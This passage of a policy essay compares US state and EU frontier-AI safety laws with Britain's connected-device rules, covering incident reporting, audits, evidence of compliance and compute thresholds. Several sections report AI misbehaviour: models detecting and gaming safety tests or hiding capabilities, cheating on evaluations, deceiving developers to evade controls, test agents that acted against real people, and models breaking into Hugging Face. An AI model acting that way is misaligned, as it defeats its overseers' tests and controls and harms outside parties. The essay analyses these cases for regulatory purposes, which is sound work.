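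The state laws also let a developer change its framework before disclosing the change. In New York, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could weaken a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. A better rule would require notice first, so that a weaker threshold took effect only after, say, 60 days.

**A safety report no later than release** All three states require a report before or when a developer deploys a new model. However, New York's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to others mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company could argue in court that the definition also excludes an experimental release, which is what Google called its launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Legislators can prevent this by stating that any release to the general public counts as deployment.

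**Incident reporting.** This gets 2 for effect because reports show a regulator what the next rule should cover. The difficulty is deciding what to report. New York's law counts four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
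- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the first item, a developer whose frontier model weights were stolen would have nothing to report until somebody was hurt. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White call the 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. But a short deadline does not help if the event does not count as an incident. The EU code of practice is better on this point because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights, whether or not anyone is injured. A first baseline should cover weight theft in the same way, along with any case where an AI agent gets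 into another organisation's systems without permission.

A first binding baseline would protect outside researchers. The New York and Illinois laws require a developer to publish a way for people to contact it, but they set no response times, whereas even Britain's device rules require a manufacturer to say when it will reply. The three state laws also do little to protect researchers from lawsuits or account suspensions for testing a model. The Federation of American Scientists has urged Congress to create a safe harbour for research on generative AI, partly because companies do not test their models adequately after release. The law would need to define good-faith research, for example by requiring researchers to leave other users' data alone and give the company time to fix a flaw before they publish it.

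**Testing for dangerous capabilities.** Tests can change what a company does, as they did when OpenAI restricted access to Astra. But a statute can name a capability without defining an adequate test for it. A careless developer could ask a model ten questions about pathogens and report that it had tested for biological weapons capabilities.

**Outside evaluation.** An independent evaluator has less reason than the developer to overlook a bad result, but has to rely on the same immature tests. A statute would also have to specify who qualifies as an evaluator, how much time they get and whether they can test the model with its safeguards off. Illinois will require narrower audits, which check whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework.

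**Weight security.** Preventing the theft of model weights would make a large difference. A minimum standard would suit some companies better than others, because a developer that publishes its weights has nothing left to protect after release. The main problem is that there is no agreed minimum. ETSI's AI security standard is a possible starting point, but ETSI wrote it for AI systems in general, not for a laboratory whose weights a foreign intelligence service might try to steal.

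The EU code shows how to make the duty a little more definite. Signatories must specify which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside hackers who do not work for a state. An inspector could then judge the defences against that aim.

### What can become binding now

Clarity scores separate the candidates better than total scores do, because the totals depend on how the criteria are weighted. If effect counted double, testing for dangerous capabilities would tie with following a framework at 8 points each. The three candidates with the lowest totals are the only ones that score zero for clarity, and that zero rules them out for now.

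The first five requirements are ready to become binding because companies already carry out most of them, at least in part, and another legislature could copy and improve the wording of the state laws.

The other three should become binding once a test method exists, and the statute can define how to determine that. For capability testing, the condition might be that two teams working separately on the same model agree on whether it has crossed a threshold. For weight security, it might be that an inspector can apply a published standard without asking the developer how to interpret it. Until then, developers can give the regulator confidential evidence of their testing and security.

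Some practices should stay voluntary. Paying researchers who find flaws is useful, but legal protection probably matters more to most of them, and a legislature has no good way to set the payments. A duty to share warnings with competitors would be hard to enforce, since companies could satisfy it by sharing trivia. Developers should also remain free to choose how they monitor their models.

### Disclosure in place of repair

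The five requirements that are ready have the same weakness as Britain's device rules. Suppose a developer's framework says it will test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and that its leaders "will consider appropriate safeguards" if the results are worrying. The tests then show that a new model would give a novice substantial help. The five requirements would let the leaders discuss this, add no safeguards, and release the model that afternoon with an accurate summary of the results.

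The developer has probably complied with New York's law. It published a framework and followed it, because its leaders did consider safeguards. Its report was truthful and on time, and the developer has no incident to report because nobody has been hurt yet. A court might find the framework too vague, since New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. California's law and the Illinois Senate's text require only a description of how they "approach" it. If people later died, their families could still sue under ordinary law, but the statute would not have prevented the harm.

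Legislators knew about this limit. According to the findings in SB 53, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the Act does not make due care a general duty. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions", although catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance.

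Even the disclosure is incomplete, because *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, lets companies black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Redaction is reasonable for weight security, but it means the public will learn least about that subject, which is also the one companies have published the least about.

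Starting with disclosure still makes sense for a first law, provided that somebody uses the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later policies will need. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request. The first formal lessons will come from New York, where the regulator must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends, starting in January 2028, a year after the state's law takes effect.

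Legislators can make disclosure more likely to lead to a fix without choosing the fix for the company. They could require a company's framework to state which test result crosses a threshold, what the company will then do and how soon. In the example, the developer would have had to promise a specific safeguard or admit in advance that it might add none. The second choice would still have been legal, but customers and journalists would have noticed it earlier.

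Incident reports could work the same way. After the first notice, the developer would have perhaps 30 days to explain the cause and what it had repaired, and would then have to report any unfinished repairs. New York may not need another statute for part of this, because its regulator can already consider requiring companies to provide information after a serious incident.

### Rules, principles and promises

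Rules specify actions, and principles specify outcomes such as adequate security. Rules are easier to obey and enforce, but they go out of date, and companies can follow their wording without achieving their purpose. Principles last longer, but they need a regulator with enough expertise to disagree with the companies.

The three states use a hybrid approach in which each developer writes its own rules and the law makes them binding. This draws on what companies know about their own models, but it also exposes the most careful company to the greatest legal risk. A developer that promises to pause when its safeguards fall behind can be fined if it carries on, while a competitor that promised only to "consider" pausing cannot.

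A common minimum for what frameworks contain would reduce that incentive. Each requirement can then be written as a rule or a principle, depending on the practice it covers. Deadlines and publication duties suit rules, because it is easy to check whether a report is on the website. Containing models during tests and protecting weights suit principles for now, because the right methods are still changing.

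Principles should also work better for AI than they would have for devices. British officials could not have discussed the meaning of "secure" with every small manufacturer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. A regulator can visit five companies and compare their practices. When the same practice works at most of them, or keeps failing, the regulator can turn that part of the principle into a rule.

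### Three bills that go further

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three stronger proposals, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

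The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original version in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting among the bill's requirements. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it.

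The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations to examine the models. Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), and argued that a law should require every company to have them.

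MONITOR would make an existing voluntary practice binding. In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government knows which companies have submitted models and what the reviewers found. It should publish at least how many models were submitted and how many were released without review, so that Congress can judge whether the voluntary version is working.

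The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the most ambitious of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The government could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

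The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of these bills. A duty to seek approval before release would not have applied, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. SAFE's tests before internal use come closer to covering this case, but a model could also escape from the government's tests.

SAFE would also be slow to take effect. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, about as long as British manufacturers had between the passing of the PSTI Act and its start date. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would apply from July 2028. But the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency orders to halt a model.

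### Whether a floor is enough

A modest baseline may be too little when one company's model can cause a catastrophe. A law that requires the company to publish its test results but lets it release the model regardless of the results may not prevent that catastrophe.

SB 53 is also weak on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework, so enforcement depends on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis lists their removal among the changes made to address opposition. Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, said it "does a little, not enough".

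A weak first law can also hinder a stronger one. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER, might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and could forestall tougher regulation. That is one critic's reading, but the general risk is real. That risk is smaller if the federal law leaves states free to go further. The sponsors of SAFE promise this in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which calls their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

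The case against requiring more is that current practice is too immature to make compulsory. *Trust but Verify* warns that a premature response could entrench ineffective policies. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, made a similar point when he endorsed the original FRONTIER Act. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

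This objection is strongest against a licence. A regulator would have to decide which models to approve, and no agreed test result shows that a model is safe. Without such a test, the regulator might approve everything, which would give false reassurance, or delay models over vague worries. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that requiring approval before release has real force only if the government's testers have the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier model.

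That argument is much weaker against the five requirements that are ready now. Better testing will not make a deadline for reporting a stolen model harmful, for example. The argument is also weak against an emergency power, which does not need a pass mark for every model. Officials would only have to show that a particular model poses a serious and immediate danger, perhaps because it has crossed its developer's own threshold and the promised safeguard has failed.

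A first statute could therefore combine the five requirements with a narrow power to halt a model, and postpone general licensing until the tests are good enough. The power would need limits because an official could misuse it or make a mistake. An order might lapse after 30 days unless a court extended it, and the statute could require the regulator to publish its reasons, except for details that would help an attacker. A mistaken order would then cost the developer a month of sales, which is a serious loss for a company with close competitors, but one it can recover from.

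## Proving compliance

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. It takes more work to check whether the company follows it, or whether a camera's factory password is hard to guess, and a law has to specify who does that work. Legislators can choose from five main kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Who pays | What it detects | How a company can game it |
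|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration: the company signs a statement that it complies | The company, but very little | Problems the company notices while preparing the statement | Sign without checking, or make a claim too vague to disprove |
| Declaration against a standard: the company checks itself against a published list | The company, mostly in staff time | Requirements it had overlooked or misread | Mark awkward requirements "not applicable" |
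| Test by an outside laboratory | The company | Failures in the unit tested | Send a specially prepared unit, or try several laboratories until one passes it |
| Certification: an approved body reviews the evidence and issues a certificate for a fixed period | The company | Failures in the product and sometimes in how the company makes and updates it | Certify a narrow version, then change it |
| Inspection by a regulator | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Things the company has hidden, if the inspector knows where to look | Delay, or tidy up before an announced visit |

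The order is only approximate, because a regulator who just reads paperwork learns less than a laboratory that takes the device apart. The checkers differ most in their motives. A company has little reason to find fault with itself, and a laboratory or certifier depends on the company for its fee, so only the regulator's inspector can fail a product without risking the loss of a customer.

### What British manufacturers sign

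Britain's device law relies on self-declaration. Each product must come with a statement of compliance, which the manufacturer prepares and signs without having to send the product to anyone for testing. Schedule 4 of the 2023 Regulations requires the statement to include:

- the product's type and batch
- the name and address of the manufacturer and any authorised representative
- a declaration that the manufacturer, or somebody acting for it, prepared the statement
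- a declaration that, in the manufacturer's opinion, it has met the security requirements or the alternative conditions that the Regulations accept
- the period of security updates that applied when the manufacturer first supplied the product
- the signatory's name, job and signature, with the place and date.

The phrase "in the manufacturer's opinion" makes it hard to prove that a statement is false. The maker of the home camera that used its serial number as its password might read that passwords must be unique, see that every serial number is different, and sign in good faith. Self-declaration will not catch this mistake, because whoever misread the rule also checks compliance with it.

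The statement still has some use. It gives an investigator a dated claim and the name of the person who made it, and a manufacturer that has to sign it is more likely to read the rules first.

Companies had trouble working out what form the statement of compliance should take. The Act requires a "document" to "accompany" the product but defines neither word. The UK government guidance leaves each business to decide how to comply and adds that the document could be digital. In the UK Government survey, manufacturers said they were unsure about both the content and the form, although the Regulations listed the minimum content. Some were also concerned about the environmental impact of paper statements. Parliament could have avoided much of this by allowing manufacturers to publish the statement at a web address printed on the box.

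Many companies planned to do more than the law required. Of the 31 that answered the survey's question about preparations, 25 had prepared or planned a self-declaration, 16 had arranged or planned outside testing, and 13 had sought or planned a formal outside assessment. These companies volunteered to take part, so they may not be typical, and some may not carry out their plans. But if about half of a typical group would pay for testing anyway, requiring it for the riskiest products would cost less than a legislator might fear.

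### Checking a device against a standard

ETSI's TS 103 701 turns the European device standard, EN 303 645, into a series of tests. The manufacturer first fills in two forms. One lists the provisions the product meets, and the other explains how it meets them, including how the factory generates passwords. A tester then checks whether the design on paper would satisfy each provision and whether the real device matches the description. The manufacturer can run these tests itself or hire a laboratory.

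This method would probably catch the camera. If the maker wrote "serial number" on the form, the design would fail before anyone tested a unit. If the maker lied, a laboratory with only one camera might miss the problem, since a single serial number can look random. The laboratory would need several cameras to see the pattern, ideally bought from a shop rather than chosen by the maker.

Under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, a product that fully follows an officially listed standard is presumed to comply, and its manufacturer can declare compliance itself. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to pay a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national government, to examine the product.

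EN 18031 is the standard for the directive's security requirements. The European Commission listed it with restrictions in a decision of 28 January 2025, about six months before the requirements applied. The standard allowed devices whose users could choose not to set a password. The Commission decided that such a device would not get the presumption of conformity, so its manufacturer could follow the standard fully and still need a notified body to assess the device.

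The restriction shows that legislators can use a standard without accepting everything in it. Industry experts write much of the text of most standards and may leave an exception that suits manufacturers. A government that can list a standard with restrictions can remove the effect of such an exception without waiting years for a new version. But companies that had already designed products around the exception had only six months to change them or find an assessor.

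The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require stronger evidence of compliance for riskier products. Most manufacturers will be able to assess their own products. Makers of routers and home security cameras will be able to do so only if they follow a recognised standard or hold a suitable certificate, while firewalls will need outside assessment even if their makers meet those conditions.

### Labels in Singapore, Japan and the United States

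Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which began in 2020, has four levels. For the lower two, the manufacturer declares that the product complies and supplies evidence. For the upper two, an approved laboratory also tests the product, and at the highest level it tries to break into it. Japan's JC-STAR scheme, launched in March 2025, also has four levels, with self-declaration for the lower two and independent evaluation for the upper two.

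Britain's acceptance of certain labels from both countries saves manufacturers from proving the same thing twice. But a lower-level label is still based largely on the manufacturer's own claims, so recognising it adds little verification to the British system. A legislator who wants a foreign label to replace testing should specify the level as well as the scheme.

The US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for consumer devices, is more demanding on paper because a product must pass tests at an accredited laboratory to earn it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the programme, has struggled to keep an organisation in charge of it. UL Solutions, the testing company chosen as lead administrator, withdrew in December 2025 after the FCC's chairman investigated its links to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program*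 (2026). Another of the label's administrators had left in August 2025, according to an FCC notice. On 13 April 2026 the FCC (2026) appointed the ioXt Alliance as the new lead, with implementation still to be finalised.

For nearly four months, the programme had no lead administrator. That caused limited harm because the label was voluntary. If Congress had banned the sale of devices without it, manufacturers might have been unable to sell even good products. A law that requires certification needs a fallback, such as letting the regulator issue temporary certificates.

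### What AI developers already produce

A system card can run to hundreds of pages, but it is still a self-declaration. The developer chooses most of the tests, runs them and decides how to describe the results. Bringing in outsiders doesn't always change this. In one developer's account of its external testing, recorded by the Future of Life Institute (2025), outside organisations chose their own methods, but company staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. A reader of such a report cannot tell whether the testers would have worded it the same way.

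The law can make false declarations riskier. The Illinois bill passed by the state Senate forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This protects honest mistakes, which is fair when the science is so uncertain. But it also means a prosecutor has to show what the company knew, so internal emails and test logs would matter more than the system card.

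The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes further by prescribing what a developer must show. Before putting a model on the market, a developer that has signed the code sends the Commission's AI Office a "Model Report". In it, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also include the test results, how it ran and scored the tests, and any reports from outside evaluators that it can share. The report is close to a declaration of compliance with a standard, although the code leaves much of the method to the developer.

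One of the code's best provisions requires at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can read them and see whether the model solved the problem or found a way around it. Five is a small number, however. If a model cheated in one run out of ten, the chance that none of the five samples would show it is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59%

The AI Office would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The code lets it ask for more, and it probably should do so routinely for tests that a release decision depends on.

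Government institutes come closer to laboratory testing. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of British government tests of leading models, in areas such as cyber security and help with biology and chemistry. Taxpayers fund the institute, so it does not need fees from developers, but it relies on them for early access to models because no British law compels them to provide it. A developer could respond to an embarrassing result by offering less access next time.

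Government testers can also cause accidents. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened its controls, then resumed most testing around the end of September (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A law that sends every frontier model to a government tester should also set security requirements for the tester, because a compliance test could itself cause the kind of incident the law is meant to prevent.

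### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance and assesses the company's internal controls for ensuring it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The version the state Senate passed gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted copies of what the company has published. The company may require them to read sensitive documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditors' report must describe any material departure from the law, and the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

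How much such an audit can establish depends on its depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this clear. AVERI, an AI auditing non-profit, led the project.

| Level | Duration | Auditor's access | Feasible as of January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Yes |
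| 2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of test logs, records of decisions and staff from several departments | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to every model and authority to examine any concern | No |
| 4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management, enough to detect deliberate deception | No |

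Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Audits at these two levels can find mistakes but are less likely to uncover fraud. Illinois's access rules seem closest to the second level, so its first audits will probably catch careless companies more often than dishonest ones.

An audit can also be accurate but examine the wrong systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may examine a well-controlled public product and miss a riskier model used only inside the company, or test a secure public service while the servers that store the model's weights are poorly protected. In June 2026, an audit of OpenAI's public products could have been correct and still missed the models that were about to break into Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole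 company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

Auditors will find it difficult to stay independent in such a small industry. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. A specialist firm whose income came equally from two frontier developers would lose half of it if one left. The Senate's text bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and may not rehire a strict one. A regulator could remove most of that pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list and collecting the fees from developers itself.

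There may also be too few auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the law as calling for a profession that does not exist. Other states have started to build one. California's SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry with standards for auditors' independence and integrity. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California will bar unregistered firms from selling AI audits, and Virginia is studying a licensing system.

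Some of the enthusiasm for auditing comes from people who might benefit from it. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, all of which test or assess technology. The industry is more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) maintains that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them. The developers are right about this, since an auditor who visits once a year will not notice an agent escaping from a test between visits. But an auditor can check whether the company has a system for detecting escapes and whether staff respond to its alerts.

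### Why a clean safety test proves less than a password test

Testing whether an AI model is dangerous is harder than testing whether a camera accepts the password "admin". A tester can type the password in, and the camera will respond the same way to anyone until its software changes. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and its answers can vary between runs even if nobody has changed it.

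A model may fail to produce a recipe for a weapon because it lacks the knowledge, because the testers prompted it poorly, or because it detected the test and withheld the answer. OpenAI has reported that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The same model might behave differently in ordinary use, where nothing suggests a test.

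Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. A test detects the capability in 90% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the remaining chance that it is dangerous is:

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

Now suppose that half of all dangerous models recognise the test and hide what they can do. The test then detects only 45% of them:

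(0.2 × 0.55) ÷ (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8) ≈ 12%

The developer would publish the same clean result in both cases, but the second leaves five times as much risk. Nobody knows what share of models hide their abilities, so a regulator cannot simply correct for it.

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers had put that software there, and investigators could eventually find it and ask who was responsible. A language model may learn to behave differently in tests without anybody intending it, and there is no equivalent piece of code for investigators to find.

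High scores can mislead too. The AI Security Institute found that models sometimes tried to cheat in its tests, and it treats its count as a minimum because its monitoring may have missed cases. If a model found the answers, its score doesn't show that it could have worked them out. Cheating on a security test may still reveal a different danger, so an evaluator should report the cheating rather than just delete the score.

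Reading a model's written reasoning helps testers understand why it passed or failed, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening.

Audit results also go out of date. A developer can change a model's instructions, filters or access to tools within days of the audit, and each change may affect what the model does. A certificate for an AI model therefore needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it earlier.

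These tests can still serve as legal evidence, but a statute should treat their two outcomes differently. If a model demonstrates a dangerous capability and the transcript shows that it did not cheat, the result is strong evidence and can safely trigger a duty to add safeguards. If the model demonstrates no such capability, the result shows that the developer tested for one, and perhaps how thoroughly. That result should not protect a developer that had other warnings, such as an employee's report or a near miss in internal use.

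A court can weigh a clean result only if the developer has also kept the right records. These would include the exact version tested, which safeguards were switched off, the testers' time and expertise, any sign that the model identified the situation as a possible test, and the full transcripts. A developer that kept only the final score should not be able to rely on it.

### One duty, five kinds of proof

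The protection of model weights shows what each kind of evidence would add. Suppose a law requires a developer to stop company insiders and outside criminals from copying its weights. There is no agreed standard yet, so suppose the legislature adopts one of the five security levels proposed in a report by RAND, an American research organisation. The EU code cites this report as relevant guidance. The developer claims that no employee acting alone can copy the weights.

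| Evidence | What it would produce | What a false claim would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A page signed by an executive, stating that no employee can copy the weights alone | Twelve engineers have accounts that let them do so, and the executive never asked |
| Declaration against a standard | A list of every stored copy, who can reach it and how the company meets each requirement | The list covers the servers used by customers and omits a copy on a research cluster |
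| Outside test | A report by security specialists who tried to steal a dummy file stored in the same way as the weights | The company allowed them to attack only its public website, or warned its security team of the date |
| Certification | A one-year certificate, based on the test, several months of access logs and interviews with staff | The company moved the weights to a new data centre a month later and kept using the certificate |
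| Inspection | An official's findings from an unannounced visit, including a comparison of the list of copies with computing records | Somebody deleted logs or hid a copy before the inspector could see it |

The evidence required further down the table is more demanding, which makes a lie easier to detect and to prove. A company that deleted logs during an inspection cannot plead ignorance the way an executive who signed a vague statement can.

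A detailed report could also help a thief, so auditors and inspectors should examine the evidence on the company's premises where possible. The public version could include only which level the company met, when, and who checked.

Weight security is easier to test than the safety of the model itself, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Servers don't have this problem, though the staff who run them might. Once legislators have an agreed standard, proving that weights are secure will be more like testing a camera than testing a model for dangerous capabilities, and certification could work reasonably well.

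### How much proof to require

The cheapest sensible option is to require the weakest evidence that would still expose a false claim of compliance. When the duty is to publish something, the publication itself is enough. A regulator can check five websites in an afternoon, so requiring a signed statement or an audit would add cost for little benefit.

Verifying that a company follows its safety framework requires an audit, because the company's own account is what needs checking. A duty to report incidents is even harder to verify, because a company that conceals an incident makes no claim for an auditor to test. Someone has to look for unreported incidents. An inspector could compare the company's internal alerts with the reports it filed, and whistleblowers could tell the inspector where to look.

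Until there are enough qualified auditors, a legislature can require a named executive to sign a yearly declaration and the company to keep the records behind it. The declaration is weak evidence when it is filed, but a later auditor or inspector can check it against the records. Illinois allowed about a year and a half between enacting its law and starting the audits. If no suitable auditors are available by then, accepting unsuitable ones would be the worst response. The regulator should be able to carry out the first audits itself, or publicly postpone them while the duty to follow the framework stays in force.

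## Coverage, enforcement and revision of the rules

A signed statement of compliance is of little use if the law does not cover the company that should sign it, or if nobody acts when the statement is false. Britain's PSTI regime places duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors. According to the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024), all three must act on a breach they know about or ought to know about, and report it to the Office (OPSS), which is the regulator.

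### Marketplaces and sellers without a brand

An importer brings a device into the UK, and a distributor is any other business that supplies it there, such as a high-street shop. These roles work well when goods pass from a factory to a wholesaler to a shop, but badly when a buyer in Leeds orders an unbranded camera through a website from a seller in Shenzhen. The table shows the same camera in four kinds of sale.

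| How the camera reaches the buyer | Who in Britain clearly has a duty |
|---|---|
| A shop buys it from a British wholesaler | The shop, as distributor, and whoever imported the camera |
| An online marketplace imports it and sells it from its own stock | The marketplace, as importer |
| An overseas seller lists it on a marketplace and stores it in a British warehouse | Possibly nobody, depending on who imported it and what the warehouse and marketplace do |
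| An overseas seller lists it on a marketplace and posts it from abroad | Probably nobody |

In the last case the manufacturer may still have a duty. The law firm Fieldfisher, in *The new UK connected products security regime*, thinks the Act probably applies directly to overseas manufacturers, but expects British authorities to have difficulty enforcing it against them. The marketplace took the payment and has assets that a regulator can reach, but it may argue that it only hosted an advertisement. *Online marketplaces*, by the campaign group Electrical Safety First, complains that these sales do not fit the traditional roles in product safety law in general. Which?'s *In Plain Sight* concludes that marketplaces have no clear legal duty to make sure the products they list are safe.

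OPSS has sometimes stretched the existing roles to cover marketplaces. It records that in September 2025 it served a notice on the marketplace OnBuy as the "distributor" of products that hold a bottle in a baby's mouth without a carer. It also records that two months later it served a notice on the Chinese seller of an unsafe toy listed on OnBuy, and that OnBuy removed the listing. Both cases came under general product safety law, so they do not settle what a marketplace must do about an insecure camera.

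Removing listings one at a time is also slow. OPSS had already issued safety alerts about the baby-feeding products when it found a new version on sale, with the bottle strapped to a soft toy. OPSS reports that it identified 22 marketplaces offering such products to British buyers.

The government proposed a broader solution on 31 March 2026. Marketplaces would have a statutory duty to prevent, identify and remove dangerous products, according to HSF Kramer's *From passive host to proactive gatekeeper*. A duty limited to dangerous products might still miss the camera, which poses no physical hazard such as fire or choking. The law firm CMS notes that the government also proposed to consider cybersecurity when deciding whether a product is safe. Whether the duty covers insecure devices may depend on that second proposal, so the final law should make clear whether a breach of the PSTI requirements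 makes a product unsafe.

Which? wants marketplaces to verify sellers before listing their products, and wants every business selling into the UK to appoint a representative there. For connected devices, a marketplace could start by requiring the seller to upload the statement of compliance. The statement must name the manufacturer and give an address, so a camera with no identifiable maker would fail the check. A dishonest seller could upload a false statement, but OPSS could then require the marketplace to remove everything that seller offers. The check would add a modest cost for small sellers, because the law already requires the document.

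### AI developers inside and outside the thresholds

Lawmakers must decide which AI developers to cover before they can decide who is responsible for a sale. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place the heaviest duties on developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois does the same. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and sets no minimum revenue.

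Computing thresholds are attractive because a developer can estimate how much computation a model will use before training begins, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. The thresholds work only if the most capable models also took the most computation to train.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counted operations as the state laws do, including later fine-tuning, most of the models it released that year were not legally frontier models in California.

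Anthropic would remain a covered company as long as at least one of its models had exceeded the training-compute threshold. But California requires developers to publish a report only before releasing a new frontier model, so Anthropic could release an equally capable model without a report if more efficient training kept it below the threshold. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful competitor might not. Developers might also not have to report incidents involving such a model.

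Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high. A regulator relying on such estimates would therefore have placed some models above the threshold when they were below it. The threshold is harder to check than it looks because the regulator would need the developer's own training records.

Better training methods will make the problem worse. As an illustration, suppose they cut the computation needed for a given capability sixfold each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need far fewer in two years:

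10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴

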